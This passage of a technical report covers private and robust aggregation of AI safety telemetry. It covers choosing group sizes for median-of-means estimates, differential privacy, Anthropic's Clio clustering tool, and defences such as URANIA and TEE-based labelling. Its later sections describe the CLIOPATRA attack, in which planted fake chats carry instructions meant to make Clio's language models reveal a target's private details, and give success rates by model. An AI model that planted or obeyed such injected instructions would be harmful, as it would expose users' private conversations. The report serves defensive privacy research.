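In this example the theorem only confirms the one-point limit that the range check already set. It is more useful for complicated estimators whose robustness is hard to analyse directly. Its main condition is demanding, because tolerating a fixed share of corrupted reports requires a failure probability that shrinks exponentially with the number of reports. Running a less reliable method many times doesn't help, since each run leaks more private information. The weaker privacy guarantee with δ also gives less protection against corrupted reports. With δ at one in a million and ε = 1, the theorem covers only about 14 corrupted reports among 10,000, up to a constant factor.

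A robust method is not automatically private. *Private Robust Estimation by Stabilizing Convex Relaxations* (2021) explains that a private method must also be insensitive to changes in ordinary reports, and must protect people whatever the data look like. The median of 1, 2, 2, 3 and 4 barely changes if one report is replaced with an absurd value, but changing one 2 to a 3 moves it from 2 to 3. Anyone who knew the other four reports could therefore learn something about the fifth from the median.

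Hopkins, Kamath and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness Implies Privacy in Statistical Estimation*, give a general way to turn a robust estimator into a private one. The collector scores every possible answer by how many reports would have to change before the robust estimator gave roughly that answer. It then picks an answer at random, strongly favouring low scores. For the median of those five reports, with answers limited to whole numbers from 0 to 5, the probabilities at ε = 1 are:

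| Answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports that would have to change | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Probability | 8% | 13% | 36% | 22% | 13% | 8% |

This method is private because changing one report changes each score by at most 1. Five reports are too few for a useful answer. With 5,000 reports in the same proportions, about 500 would have to change before the median became 3, so the collector would answer 2 almost every time. The method would not work for a mean of reports with no limit on their values, because changing one report could give the mean any value. Every wrong answer would then have a score of 1, however many people took part.

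The method needs a limited range of possible answers, such as a rate between 0% and 100%. Calculating the scores can take impractically long for estimates made up of many numbers, although Hopkins and colleagues found efficient versions for some standard problems. Asi, Ullman and Zakynthinou discovered the same transformation independently. Northeastern University's summary of their work, *From Robustness to Privacy and Back*, says that earlier general methods had larger errors than necessary. Researchers still use the theorems in both directions, and *Computation-Utility-Privacy Tradeoffs in Bayesian Estimation* (2026) notes that the step from robustness to privacy also works for quantities calculated from the data themselves, such as the rate among the assistants that actually reported.

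### The limit without a trusted collector

These theorems protect people from whoever reads the published result, but not from the collector, which must see every report to calculate the scores. Dwork and Smith (2009) recall in *Differential Privacy for Statistics* that differential privacy was originally meant for this setting, with a trustworthy curator such as the Census Bureau. An AI developer could run the calculation inside a TEE or split it between independent servers, but users would then have to trust the hardware, or trust the servers not to collude.

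If each user has to hide their data from the collector, privacy and robustness work against each other. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning*, studied n users who each hold s pieces of data, with a server that follows the protocol but tries to learn what they are. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the squared error in estimating d numbers is at least proportional to

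d/(ε²ns²) + β/(ε²s²) + βG².

The first term is the error that privacy adds when every user is honest. The last term is the error that corruption adds without privacy, where G measures how much honest users differ. The middle term is the extra error from combining the two, and it is zero if there is either no corruption or no privacy requirement.

In the proof, one user has real data and the others have artificial data, with a small minority all at −1 and the rest at +1. The server cannot identify the honest users, so its estimate must be reasonably accurate for every group that could be the honest majority. Some of those groups include the user with real data, so the estimate must reflect that data to some extent. Known limits on how accurately a private method can reveal one person's data therefore limit the accuracy of the whole estimate.

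Allouah and colleagues also describe a training method that matches this limit up to a logarithmic factor for a standard class of problems. Each user adds noise to their training updates, and the server averages the subset of updates that agree most closely. Finding that subset can require checking every possible choice of users to exclude. With 20 corrupted users among 100, there are about 5 × 10^20 choices, so the method is practical only for small systems.

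The middle term is βn/d times the first, where βn is the number of corrupted users and d is the number of values to estimate. For a model with a million parameters and 100 corrupted users, the middle term is negligible by comparison. For a single rate, it would be much larger than the first, which suggests that the conflict between privacy and robustness affects simple statistics more than model training.

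However, the formula does not apply directly to a one-bit safety flag. The theorem's conditions on δ contradict each other when each user holds only one piece of data, and its proof uses values that can be much larger than 1. For single flags, the relevant limit is the one Cheu and colleagues proved for local noise, where the harm from corrupted reports grows in proportion to β/ε.

*Balancing Privacy, Robustness, and Efficiency in Machine Learning* (2023) treats efficiency as a third goal that competes with privacy and robustness. For safety telemetry, the more practical choice is often how much efficiency to give up. A developer can accept the large errors of local noise, or spend more on secure aggregation, range checks and independent servers, which allow much less noise and keep any one report from counting more than it should.

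## Choosing the group size

A developer that compares group totals has to choose a group size, m. Robustness sets a maximum for m because, as Jahani-Nezhad and colleagues note, false reports are easier to hide in large groups, while privacy sets a minimum. Both limits and the worked numbers below are calculated from published formulas, not measured in a deployed system.

### The ceiling

Suppose an attacker controls a share β of n reports and can choose their groups. The most damaging plan puts each false report in a different group, which contaminates βn of the n/m groups. A median over groups survives as long as fewer than half are contaminated, so

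βn < n/(2m), or m < 1/(2β).

With β = 1%, groups must have fewer than 50 members. *Generalization Bounds in the Presence of Outliers* (2020) gives the equivalent rule that there should be at least twice as many groups as outliers, because even one outlier could shift its group's average to any value.

de Juan and Mazuelas (2025), in *On the Optimality of the Median-of-Means Estimator under Adversarial Contamination*, prove that this limit holds even against an attacker who reads all the honest reports before deciding which to replace. Each replaced report changes only one group average. Replacing βn reports can therefore move the median by at most βn places in the sorted list of honest group averages, and below the limit that place still holds an honest average.

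If the groups are random and the attacker cannot influence them, some false reports land in the same group and are wasted. A group of m has no false reports with probability (1 − β)^m. On average, fewer than half the groups are contaminated as long as

m < 0.69/β,

where 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2. With β = 1%, the largest such group has 68 members. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) objects that random grouping makes honest averages less variable but greatly weakens worst-case robustness. A developer that cannot show that its groups are random should use the stricter limit of 1/(2β).

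Other robust rules can require smaller groups. One of the filters that Zhu and colleagues analyse has a breakdown point of one third. With β = 1%, that limits groups to 33 members if the attacker chooses which groups the false reports fall in, and to 40 if they fall at random. In HeteroSAg, where most totals combine two groups, Elkordy and Avestimehr's limit works out to just under 1/(4β), or 24 members at the same β.

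### A margin for bad luck and a wrong β

A limit that holds on average can fail in a particular round. When 100 of 10,000 reports are false and the reports are randomly split into groups of 68, half or more of the groups are contaminated in over 40% of rounds. With groups of 60, this happens in 1% to 2% of rounds, and with groups of 55 it almost never happens.

Small populations need a wider margin. With 600 reports, groups of 50 give only 12 totals. If six of the reports are false, they all land in different groups about 23% of the time, contaminating half the totals.

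For an attacker who can choose which reports to replace, de Juan and Mazuelas's theorem includes a margin for chance. It requires

√(ln(2/δ)/(2k)) + βm < 1/2,

where k is the number of groups and δ is the accepted probability of failure. With 10,000 reports, β = 1% and δ = 1%, this lowers the largest permitted group from 49 to 39. Close to that limit the guarantee is weak, because the median may be as far off as one of the most extreme honest group averages. At its most cautious setting, their recipe for a useful error bound requires at least 2.5 groups for every corrupted report, and at least 530 groups for 99% confidence. That means groups of 18 for 10,000 reports and groups of 40 for a million.

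A developer rarely knows how many of its reports are false, so a wrong estimate of β is usually a bigger danger than bad luck. Random groups of 50 work well at β = 1%, but half of them are contaminated once β reaches 1.4%. With groups of 20, that doesn't happen until β reaches 3.4%. An attacker who adds fake accounts could raise β from 1% to 1.4% much more easily than to 3.4%.

### The floor

Elkordy, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Privacy Does Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation Guarantee?*, calculated how much a total reveals about one participant. They used mutual information, the average reduction in an observer's uncertainty about that person's data. They measured it in bits, but the formulas are simpler in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

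For independent and roughly normal reports with variance σ², a group total has variance mσ². To someone who already knows one member's report, only (m − 1)σ² remains uncertain. The total therefore carries

½ ln(m/(m − 1)) ≈ 1/(2m) nats

about each member. The full bound adds a correction for data that are not normal, which also shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/m. For training updates, Elkordy and colleagues multiply the bound by the number of independent directions in which an update can vary. A report with 20 independent counters leaks about 20 times as much as a report with one.

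They tested the prediction by training image classifiers with 2 to 50 users and estimating the leakage with a neural network. With more than 20 users, one round revealed less than 2% of the information in a user's batch of handwritten digits, and less than 5% for a batch of small colour photographs. The proof assumes that everyone's data come from the same distribution and doesn't cover common types of neural network. The experiments included some of those networks and showed a similar decline.

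These percentages look reassuring because a batch of 32 images contains a lot of information. A flag that is 1 for 2% of users contains only 0.098 nats. An exact calculation shows that the total for a group of 10 reveals, on average, 36% of the information in one user's flag. The share falls to 24% for a group of 20, 12% for a group of 50 and 6% for a group of 100.

Leakage can also build up from round to round. Elkordy and colleagues' bound grows in proportion to the number of rounds, and so did the leakage in their experiments. If someone's flag stays the same all year, 52 weekly totals in groups of 20 give a bound of 1.3 nats. A yes/no flag contains at most 0.69 nats, so by then the bound no longer guarantees any privacy for that flag.

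Only honest members who stay connected count towards m, because a collector can subtract colluders' reports from the total and dropouts add nothing to it. In a group of 20, five colluders and three dropouts reduce m to 12 and raise the leakage from 0.026 to 0.044 nats.

A designer therefore has to start with larger groups than the target suggests. If 20% of accounts might collude and 10% of the rest drop out, that leaves 72% of each group useful. Groups of 28 keep 20 useful members on average, but many end up with fewer. Keeping at least 20 in nearly every group requires groups of about 40, which already exceeds the stricter ceiling when β = 1%.

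### Why the average is not a guarantee

Mutual information measures average privacy loss, but an unlucky person can lose much more. *Differentially Private Federated Learning without Noise Addition* (Zhang, Psounis and Avestimehr, 2024) gives an example with four users, three of whom send updates whose last quarter is all zeros. The fourth user's update has other values there, so the total reveals those values exactly, even though nobody saw an individual update.

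The total of a group's safety flags often reveals what every member sent. If a classifier fires for 2% of users, 67% of groups of 20 have a total of 0, so the collector knows that every member sent a 0. A total of 1 raises the probability that any given member sent the flag from 2% to 5%, or to 10% in a group of 10.

An exact total cannot be differentially private, however large the group, because a total of 0 is impossible if anyone sent a 1. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the conditions that would make totals alone differentially private almost never hold in practice. They propose adding noise mainly in directions where the updates don't already vary enough to hide a change.

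The floor is a policy choice because no theory determines how much leakage is acceptable. A developer might decide that when a group's total is 1, no member should be more than 5% likely to have contributed the 1, which requires at least 20 honest members per group. The minimum cluster size in Anthropic's Clio is a similar floor, but it has no corresponding ceiling because Clio doesn't use the median of its clusters to resist false reports.

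### Ten thousand reports at four group sizes

The table applies these formulas to 10,000 reports split randomly into groups, with β = 1%. The noise column gives the error in the overall rate of a yes/no flag when each group total has its own noise at ε = 1. This error grows with the square root of the number of groups.

| Group size | Groups | Contaminated groups (expected) | Leakage per member | Noise error at ε = 1 | β that would contaminate half the groups |
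|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 96 (10%) | 0.053 nats | 0.45 points | 6.7% |
| 20 | 500 | 91 (18%) | 0.026 nats | 0.32 points | 3.4% |
| 50 | 200 | 79 (40%) | 0.010 nats | 0.20 points | 1.4% |
| 100 | 100 | 63 (63%) | 0.005 nats | 0.14 points | 0.7% |

At m = 100 the median fails, because an attacker who can send values of any size controls more than half the totals. A range check would still limit the damage, but the median would no longer add dependable protection. Groups of 50 work only if the estimate of β is good. Groups of 20 tolerate more than three times the expected corruption, but they leak about two and a half times as much as groups of 50.

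*Defense against Poisoning Attacks under Shuffle-DP* (2026) tested a different grouping scheme and also found a best size between the extremes, with the error under attack falling and then rising as the groups grew. Larger groups need fewer noisy counters, so each counter can have a larger share of the privacy budget. But the method also ignores one group, so it loses more data when the groups are larger. The best size for this scheme doesn't carry over to a median of group totals.

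### Rare events

The median has a further problem with rare flags. If a classifier fires for a share p of users, a group's total is 0 with probability (1 − p)^m. The median total is therefore 0 unless

m > 0.69/p.

At p = 2%, groups need at least 35 members. With the groups of 20 in the table, the developer would report that the classifier never fires.

Together with the ceiling for random groups, this leaves a usable size only if

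0.69/p < m < 0.69/β,

which requires p to be larger than β. With p = 2% and β = 1%, the window runs from 35 to 68, or to about 55 with a margin for bad luck. If the attacker can place the false reports, the theorem's margin leaves only 35 to 39. At p = 0.5%, groups would need 139 members, and by then false reports would have contaminated about 75% of them. The median cannot measure an event that is rarer than the lies about it.

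Even inside the window, the median of flag totals is a coarse measure. A group of 50 can only have a whole number of firings, so its rate moves in steps of two percentage points. For any true rate between about 1.4% and 3.3%, the median total is 1, which the collector reads as 2%, so the firing rate could double within that range without changing the published figure.

A trimmed mean moves in finer steps but still undercounts rare events. With 500 groups of 20, the collector might drop the 100 highest and 100 lowest totals, since 100 false reports cannot contaminate more than 100 groups. If nobody lied and the true rate were 2%, the estimate would be 1.1%.

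Adding noise for differential privacy spreads out the whole-number totals, which helps a little. At ε = 1, the median of the noisy totals from groups of 20 corresponds to a rate of about 1.6%, with a random error of 0.35 percentage points. A single noisy total for all 10,000 users would be correct on average, with a random error of 0.014 percentage points.

The same condition applies to rare kinds of user. In the earlier example, 3% of users were nurses, so the median group contains a nurse only when groups have at least 23 members. This is why groups of ten lost the nurses' misfires and groups of 100 kept them.

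Model training can fail in a similar way. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (2020) describes an experiment in which each category of training data had a fraction as many examples as the one before. Under existing robust rules, the models learned only the two or three most common categories, even though there were no attackers.

### When grouping is worth its privacy cost

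Without grouping, the collector sees one range-checked total over everyone, and the average can shift by at most βB, where B is the highest value allowed. Grouping has to keep the shift clearly smaller than that to justify showing the collector many smaller totals.

For roughly normal data, the shift in a grouped median depends on how much honest reports vary. False reports contaminate about a share βm of the groups, and at worst push all of those totals to the top. The median then moves up through the honest group averages by about βm/2 of their number. Those averages have a standard deviation of σ/√m, and near the middle of a normal distribution the move amounts to about 1.25βm standard deviations. The shift is therefore about

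1.25βσ√m.

An attacker who can see the honest reports and replace chosen ones can double this shift. The formula also underestimates the shift near the ceiling. With β = 1% and m = 50, it gives 0.09σ, but the exact figure is 0.13σ. Since the shift grows with m, the largest permitted group size is rarely the best.

With the exact figures for β = 1%, grouping works better than the range check when the allowed range is more than about 6σ for groups of 20, or 13σ for groups of 50. Counts with a generous limit easily meet this condition. In the earlier example with counts up to 100, false reports raised the plain average from 0.5 to about 1.5. If honest counts have a standard deviation of 0.7, the median of exact totals from groups of 20 rises from 10 to 11, so the estimated average rises only from 0.50 to 0.55.

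There is much less to gain for single flags. Suppose the collector receives 298 1s among 10,000 reports and knows that 100 reports are false. The honest rate is 198/9,900, or 2%, if all the false reports are 1s, and 298/9,900, or 3%, if they are all 0s. The collector sees the same reports in both cases, so any rule it uses must be wrong by at least half a percentage point in one of them. *Fixing by Mixing* includes a general lower bound of this kind on the worst-case error of any robust rule.

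For a yes/no safety flag, a single range-checked total is usually enough. It is wrong by at most one point, and even a perfect rule could only halve that worst-case error. The single total also hides each person among 10,000 others and needs far less noise.

Lopsided data reduce the benefit of grouping. If a few users have very high counts, most group averages fall slightly below the true average, and so does their median. Larger groups reduce this error but increase the damage from false reports. De Juan and Mazuelas prove that the unavoidable error is proportional to β for a class of symmetric distributions that includes the normal distribution, to β^(2/3) for lopsided data without heavy tails, and to √β if the data are only known to have a finite variance. With β = 1%, these errors are 1%, 4.6% and 10% of σ, before multiplying by constants that can be large.

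Noise is a more serious obstacle. In the same example, the noise in each group total at ε = 1 is large enough to hide the false reports, and they can shift the estimate by about 0.7 firings per user, compared with 1.0 for the plain average. The grouped estimate also has a random error of 0.22 firings, compared with 0.014. When noise dominates like this, the shift is roughly

βB × (1 − e^(−ε))/ε,

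which is 0.63βB at ε = 1 and 0.25βB at ε = 4. The large gain from grouping therefore depends on exact totals or weak privacy.

A developer can avoid most of this loss by keeping the group totals inside a TEE, or splitting them between independent servers, and releasing only a private version of the median. In the same example, at least 21 reports would have to change before the median total fell from 10 to 9. The method that turns a robust estimate into a private one would therefore return 10 almost every time at ε = 1. Grouping would still give some protection if someone broke into the TEE, because they would find totals for groups of 20 people instead of individual reports.

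Long reports offer the most room for improvement and leak the most. In a group of 20, a single counter leaks 0.026 nats, and a report with 20 independent counters leaks about 0.5 nats. Reducing the whole report's leakage to 0.026 nats would require groups of about 400, far above the ceiling at β = 1%.

### A procedure for choosing m

1. Compare the allowed range with the spread of honest reports, using test devices or an earlier private survey. If the report is a single flag, or the range is less than about ten times the spread, use a range-checked total and don't group.
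2. Choose a pessimistic β. Use a ceiling of 1/(2β) if anyone might influence the groups and 0.69/β if the assignment is verifiably random, then subtract a margin for chance. For 10,000 reports and β = 1%, that leaves about 39 and 55.
3. Decide how many honest, connected members each total must include. Divide by the share of accounts expected to meet that description, and add enough members to protect unlucky groups.
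4. If the result has to reflect an event or a kind of user with frequency p, raise the floor to at least 0.69/p.
5. Use the smallest m that meets both floors, provided it is below the ceiling. This limits the damage from false reports and leaves room for a higher β than expected.
6. Put each report in only one group, and withhold any total that has lost too many members.

Suppose 10,000 assistants report a weekly risk score from 0 to 100, and honest scores have a standard deviation of 5. The developer fears that 1% of reports are false and wants at least 15 honest members in every total. If 10% of accounts might collude and 10% of the rest drop out, groups of 19 would meet that minimum on average, and groups of 28 would meet it in nearly every case. A group size of 28 is also below the stricter ceiling of 39. With exact totals, false reports could shift the median by about 0.4 points, compared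 with 1 point for a range-checked average. Whether this smaller shift justifies revealing 357 small totals depends on how the developer will use the score.

If the floor is above the ceiling, the first thing to try is reducing β. Device attestation and limits on reports per account can do this, and halving β doubles the ceiling. Longer rounds help with rare events. A problem that affects 0.5% of users each week, mostly different users each time, affects about 2% over four weeks. If β stays at 1%, a group size of 35 then satisfies both limits, but the developer has to wait four weeks for each figure.

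The collector can also take a median over everyone without forming groups. In *Giskard*, the collector privately counts how many reports lie at or below a trial value, then raises or lowers that value and counts again. Finding the median of whole numbers from 0 to 127 takes about seven counts. With 100 corrupted reports among 10,000, the result lies between the 4,901st and 5,001st of the 9,900 sorted honest values, apart from a small rounding error. This works for scores, but the median of individual flags or rare counts is still 0. Comparing hidden distances also avoids groups, but the privacy loss is acceptable only for long reports.

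If none of these works, the developer can use the range-checked total and publish how far corrupted reports could have shifted it. For example, if the measured flag rate is 2.98% and up to 1% of reports are corrupted, the rate among honest reports could be between 2% and 3%.

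## Summaries of conversations and minimum cluster sizes

A collector can't hide short descriptions of conversations in a total or take their median, as it can with numbers. Instead, it can group conversations about similar subjects, have a language model describe each group, and withhold any group that is too small. Anthropic's tool Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, works this way. Unlike random groups, its groups depend on what people write, so people can influence which group their conversations join.

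### How Clio turns conversations into clusters

1. A small language model reads each conversation and answers a question about it in a sentence or two, such as what the user wanted. Its prompt tells it to leave out names, places and other identifying details.
2. A second model turns each answer into a list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings get similar lists. K-means clustering then sorts the lists. It starts with k central points, assigns every list to the nearest one, moves each point to the average of its lists, and repeats until the clusters settle.
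3. The system discards clusters with too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. A larger model reads a sample of answers from each remaining cluster and writes a title and a short summary, again leaving out private details.
5. A model rates each summary for privacy on a scale from 1 to 5, and the system removes those rated 1 or 2.

According to *Clio*, a run on 100,000 conversations costs about $49, or a twentieth of a cent per conversation. In a test on 19,476 synthetic conversations with known subjects, the system put 94% into the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing.

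Clio doesn't offer differential privacy because its developers found formal guarantees hard to apply to rich text. Instead, they rely on several imperfect layers of protection. They define private information as anything that could identify a person or a small group, such as a business with 15 employees. They found none in the final clusters from a run on 5,000 real conversations, but this check only measured accidental leaks, since nobody was trying to extract private information.

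Clusters are better at showing what kinds of problem exist than how common they are. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) advises researchers not to treat cluster sizes as precise measurements, because two runs on the same data produce different clusters. The prompts also favour clear descriptions of harm, so a label can sound worse than the typical conversation in its cluster. When asked what the assistant did wrong, the model finds a fault, however small, in every conversation. Anthropic recommends multiple-choice questions for measuring how often something happens. Tallying the answers gives counts, to which the methods for hidden totals apply.

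### Safety work without the minimum size

When Anthropic's safety staff use Clio, they turn off the minimum cluster size and the privacy audit, and they can trace results to accounts, because they need to act against particular users. Only a few authorized employees can see these results. The minimum size therefore protects people from researchers and the public, but not from the company's investigators.

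In one safety run, Clio found a large cluster of conversations from many accounts that all asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but the accounts belonged to a coordinated spam operation, and Anthropic removed them. Other runs found accounts that shared an elaborate prompt for sexual role-play, and people reselling access to Claude. Anthropic also ran Clio after releasing a model that could operate a computer, and before the 2024 US elections, to look for kinds of misuse it hadn't anticipated.

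Clio can also show where a safety classifier goes wrong. Anthropic had a Claude model rate how concerning each conversation was from 1 to 5, then compared each cluster's average rating with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The two measures mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71. Where they disagreed, staff found that the classifiers too often flagged job applications, security-related programming and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters, and too rarely flagged translations of sexually explicit text. Because the comparison assumes the model's ratings are correct, it misses any mistake that the model and the classifiers share.

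Distance filters would have discarded the nurses' misfires, while a cluster of questions about drug doses would show that the nurses share a problem. But a problem has to affect enough people to form a cluster. Clio's developers say it isn't useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse, and they don't ban accounts based on clusters alone.

### Summaries that quote people

A minimum cluster size doesn't stop a summary from repeating what one person wrote. *CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) tested this by planting recognizable strings, such as invented email addresses, in about 60% of 3,000 synthetic conversations. When the summaries quoted example conversations, 50 of the 52 clusters that contained planted strings leaked at least one.

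Mehta then withheld clusters with fewer than 25 conversations and used pattern matching to delete email addresses, phone numbers and similar strings from the summaries. No planted string appeared in the output, but the number of published clusters fell from 54 to 32.

Most of the improvement probably came from the deletion. Mehta didn't test the two safeguards separately, but the 32 remaining clusters still contained 1,699 of the 1,835 planted strings, with at least one in each cluster. The deletion patterns matched the planted strings' format, so the result doesn't show how well deletion handles unfamiliar details. The patterns would miss a phrase like "the only midwife in the village".

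The threshold in this test was a number of conversations, so one person with 25 conversations could make up an entire cluster. Clio avoids that problem by also requiring a minimum number of accounts. Neither rule verifies that the accounts belong to real people.

### Filling a cluster with fake chats

An attacker can apply the subtraction attack to text. Suppose a system withholds clusters with fewer than 50 conversations. An attacker who knows a few facts about someone writes 49 fake conversations that resemble what that person probably asked. If the target's conversation joins the same cluster, the cluster reaches 50 and the system publishes a summary. Otherwise, the cluster stays hidden.

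In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested such an attack on a local copy of Clio. Their fake chats also contained instructions meant to make the models reveal the target's details. They mixed 1,000 chats from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with AI assistants, with a synthetic chat about a medical problem, and repeated the test for 100 such targets. The attacker knew the target's age, gender and one symptom, and tried to pick the target's disease from a list. A language model that guessed from those facts without seeing any summaries was right for 22% of targets.

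In the simple attack, a program searched the summaries for matching words and used the language model's guess if it found none. In the stronger attack, a language model read the summaries. The last two columns give the simple attack's results when it could return no answer instead of a guess.

| Models running Clio | Simple attack: correct | Stronger attack: correct | Answered when allowed to abstain | Correct among those answers |
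|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 71% | 81% | 65% | 98.4% |
| Gemma | 37% | 44% | 19% | 100% |
| LLaMA | 37% | 42% | 20% | 100% |
| Claude | 34% | 39% | 17% | 100% |

The paper's abstract gives a figure of up to 65% of chats with nearly 100% precision, which matches the Qwen run in which the attacker could abstain. The corresponding figure for Claude models is 17%. The 34% in the same row is higher because it includes guesses the attacker could have made without Clio. By subtraction, about half of those correct answers came from the summaries and the rest from guessing.

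The abstaining attacker is more worrying because it knows which of its answers to trust. An attacker that is right a third of the time but can't tell when learns much less about any one person.

Annamalai and colleagues also tested Clio's privacy audit on 163 summaries from which the attack had extracted a disease. The audit flagged none of them and gave more than half the best possible rating. The auditing model treated age, gender and illness as ordinary details, although the combination can identify someone.

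The attack became much weaker as the data grew. With Claude models and an attacker who knew five symptoms, the abstention rate rose from 74% at 1,000 chats to 92% at 10,000 and 98% at 100,000. The average cluster size stayed at 50, so there were more clusters and the fake chats joined the target's cluster less often. With 100 targets, a 98% abstention rate means that the attack exposed two people, which is too few to estimate its success rate or precision well. Annamalai and colleagues argue that even a handful of clear exposures is a serious breach, and a low average risk does not reduce the harm to the people exposed.

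The experiment made some things easier for the attacker than they would be in practice. Each target had only one chat, which was always in the data. The copy of Clio required a minimum number of chats per cluster but had no separate check on accounts. The fixed list of diseases also made answers easier to recognize. But Annamalai and colleagues didn't need to know the target's name or break into any system, and a variant of the attack extracted secret software keys from 56 of 100 synthetic programming chats.

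The researchers expect fake chats to threaten similar tools at OpenAI, Microsoft and Google, but they didn't test those tools. OpenAI's study of ChatGPT, for example, used fixed labels and published only results that covered at least 100 users. Fixed labels give a model less opportunity to reveal someone's words, but fake users could still make up most of the 100.

### Anthropic's reply and the audit

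Annamalai and colleagues reported the weakness to Anthropic, which commented on the attack's feasibility and acknowledged the general risk. The company said it was exploring tighter limits on who can use Clio and better filters for sensitive content in both the first descriptions and the cluster summaries.

In August 2026, Anthropic opened the tool's output to more people. Its *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot with research groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Each group studied about 250,000 conversations from April and May. The researchers chose the questions and received only cluster summaries and counts, which Anthropic then published. Anthropic staff read every cluster first and altered or removed 1.8% to 3.3% in each study.

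A privacy lab at Imperial College London also spent two weeks trying to identify users from the published clusters, with $1,000 in Claude credits. It identified no one, but it linked one cluster to a popular open-source tool because the summary had kept some of the tool's distinctive wording. Anthropic doesn't count this as a privacy violation, but it plans to raise the minimum cluster size substantially in future studies.

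The Imperial researchers received clusters from conversations that had already taken place, so they couldn't test an attack that begins with planting fake chats. Anthropic considered that attack separately and judged it possible but far too difficult for what an attacker would gain. It publishes the dates of a study only afterwards, so an outsider wouldn't know when to plant chats or what the study would be about. The fake chats would also have to be selected in random sampling, form a cluster, and pass automated and human review.

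Sampling makes this attack harder. If a study included one conversation in 400, an attacker would need to plant about 19,600 chats to get 49 into the sample, and the target's own chat would still have only a 1 in 400 chance of being included. Raising the minimum cluster size from 50 to 500 would increase the number of planted chats needed to about 200,000, but it would also hide any topic that makes up less than 0.2% of a sample of 250,000.

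Annamalai and colleagues object that Anthropic assumed the wrong attacker. A researcher in the program, or someone the researcher knows, could learn a study's design in advance. METR's study compared conversations from before and after the release of a Claude model, so anyone who knew the plan might have guessed roughly when the sampling would happen. On the number of chats, they cite Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse as evidence that malicious actors routinely insert conversations on a huge scale. They think an audit should assume attackers have more power than seems practical today.

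Both sides may be right about different questions. The audit is good evidence that readers of these particular clusters can't easily identify users. It provides little evidence about whether someone who takes part in creating the clusters could do so, and a minimum cluster size makes that person's attack harder but doesn't prevent it.

### Clusters with differential privacy

In *URANIA*, Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025) built a version of this pipeline that is differentially private even if its language models do not follow their instructions. Peter Kairouz of Google co-authored both this work and the attack on Clio.

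Urania's clustering algorithm produces noisy cluster centers and does not publish which conversation belongs to which cluster. The system then adds noise to each cluster's size before comparing it with the minimum. It samples conversations from each remaining cluster, and a language model chooses up to five keywords for each conversation from a fixed list of about 200. The system counts the keywords, adds noise to the counts, and gives only the keywords with the highest noisy counts to the model that writes the summary, which never receives any conversation text.

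The noisy size check weakens the trick with 49 fake chats. Under an exact minimum of 50, the cluster appears only if the target is in it. With noise at ε = 1, the cluster passes the check 73% of the time if the target is there and 27% of the time if not, so its appearance is much weaker evidence that the target is there. Noise also protects the keywords. A disease mentioned in one conversation adds 1 to a count, while the noise in that count has a standard deviation of about 7 at ε = 1.

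Liu and colleagues measured the loss in topic coverage by checking how many of the topics found by a simplified copy of Clio also appeared in Urania's summaries. Each ε value below is the sum of the privacy budgets for the clusters, their sizes, the keyword counts and the keyword list.

| Total ε | Topics recovered |
|---|---|
| No noise | 91% |
| 17 | 72% |
| 14 | 46% |
| 8 | 27% |
| 5 | 8% |

The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 at the weakest privacy setting to 300 at the strongest. Liu and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to the clustering algorithm, which places many noisy centres far from any conversations. They can't tell which topics disappear first. This is a serious gap for safety work because an unusual kind of misuse could be among those topics.

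Even the strongest setting, ε = 5, is weak by the usual standards, since one conversation can change the probability of a result by a factor of up to 148. The guarantee covers only a single conversation, so someone with many conversations gets less protection.

Language models comparing the two systems' summaries preferred Urania's in 62% to 70% of cases. But when a model rated the summaries separately, both systems averaged below 1.4 out of 5, so this preference doesn't show that Urania's summaries are good.

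Annamalai and colleagues tried their attack on Urania, using the list of diseases as Urania's keywords. At ε = 25, the attacker's answers were right 48% of the time with Claude models and 51% with Qwen, compared with 100% for both on Clio. The noise sometimes put the wrong disease in the summaries, so the attacker could not rely on them. At ε = 50, which adds less noise, the answers were right 65% of the time with Claude and 100% with Qwen. Differential privacy protected against the attack better than the automated audit did, but only with enough noise to damage the summaries as well.

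### One transcript at a time

The system Lagzdin and Ramage described for Pixel's Recorder app avoids most of this damage because a language model inside its TEE labels transcripts by topic, and analysts see only noisy counts of the labels, not free text.

*Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes how the phone controls what happens to a transcript. The phone encrypts it and attaches a policy that lists the programs allowed to process it and the amount of noise they must add. A key service, also inside a TEE, gives the decryption key only to those programs. The phone first checks that Google has recorded the key service's software and the policy in a public log, which prevents Google from secretly giving one user a different policy.

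The key service also limits how many published results can include the same upload. Without this limit, Google could produce many noisy totals from the same transcripts and average away the noise. An operator who restarted the service to erase its record of how often each upload had been used would also destroy the decryption keys.

The language model processes one transcript at a time, and the system resets it before the next, so instructions hidden in a fake transcript can't make the model reveal someone else's. The attack was possible in Clio because the model that writes a summary reads descriptions from many users at once.

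The privacy guarantee doesn't depend on the prompt. If the model doesn't follow its instructions and outputs someone's name as a label, the system still limits that upload's contribution, adds noise to the count and withholds labels that are too rare. Side channels, such as the length of the encrypted data, remain a weakness.

The 2025 paper treats each upload as a separate unit, so a person who sends ten recordings has up to ten times the privacy loss. Slides that USENIX published for a 2026 talk report a stronger guarantee of ε = 1 per user for finding new labels. They also describe production runs of up to roughly 100,000 inputs using the small model Gemma 3 4B on ordinary processors.

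The noise hardly affects the counts of common labels. If each upload receives one label and ε is 1, the count for a label on 2,000 of 100,000 uploads would usually be off by only one or two. The system loses more information about rare labels. When analysts don't list the labels in advance, the system has to hide any label that might come from only one person. Under a common rule, with δ at one in a million, it shows a label only if the noisy count is above about 14. A label shared by ten people would appear less than 1% of the time.

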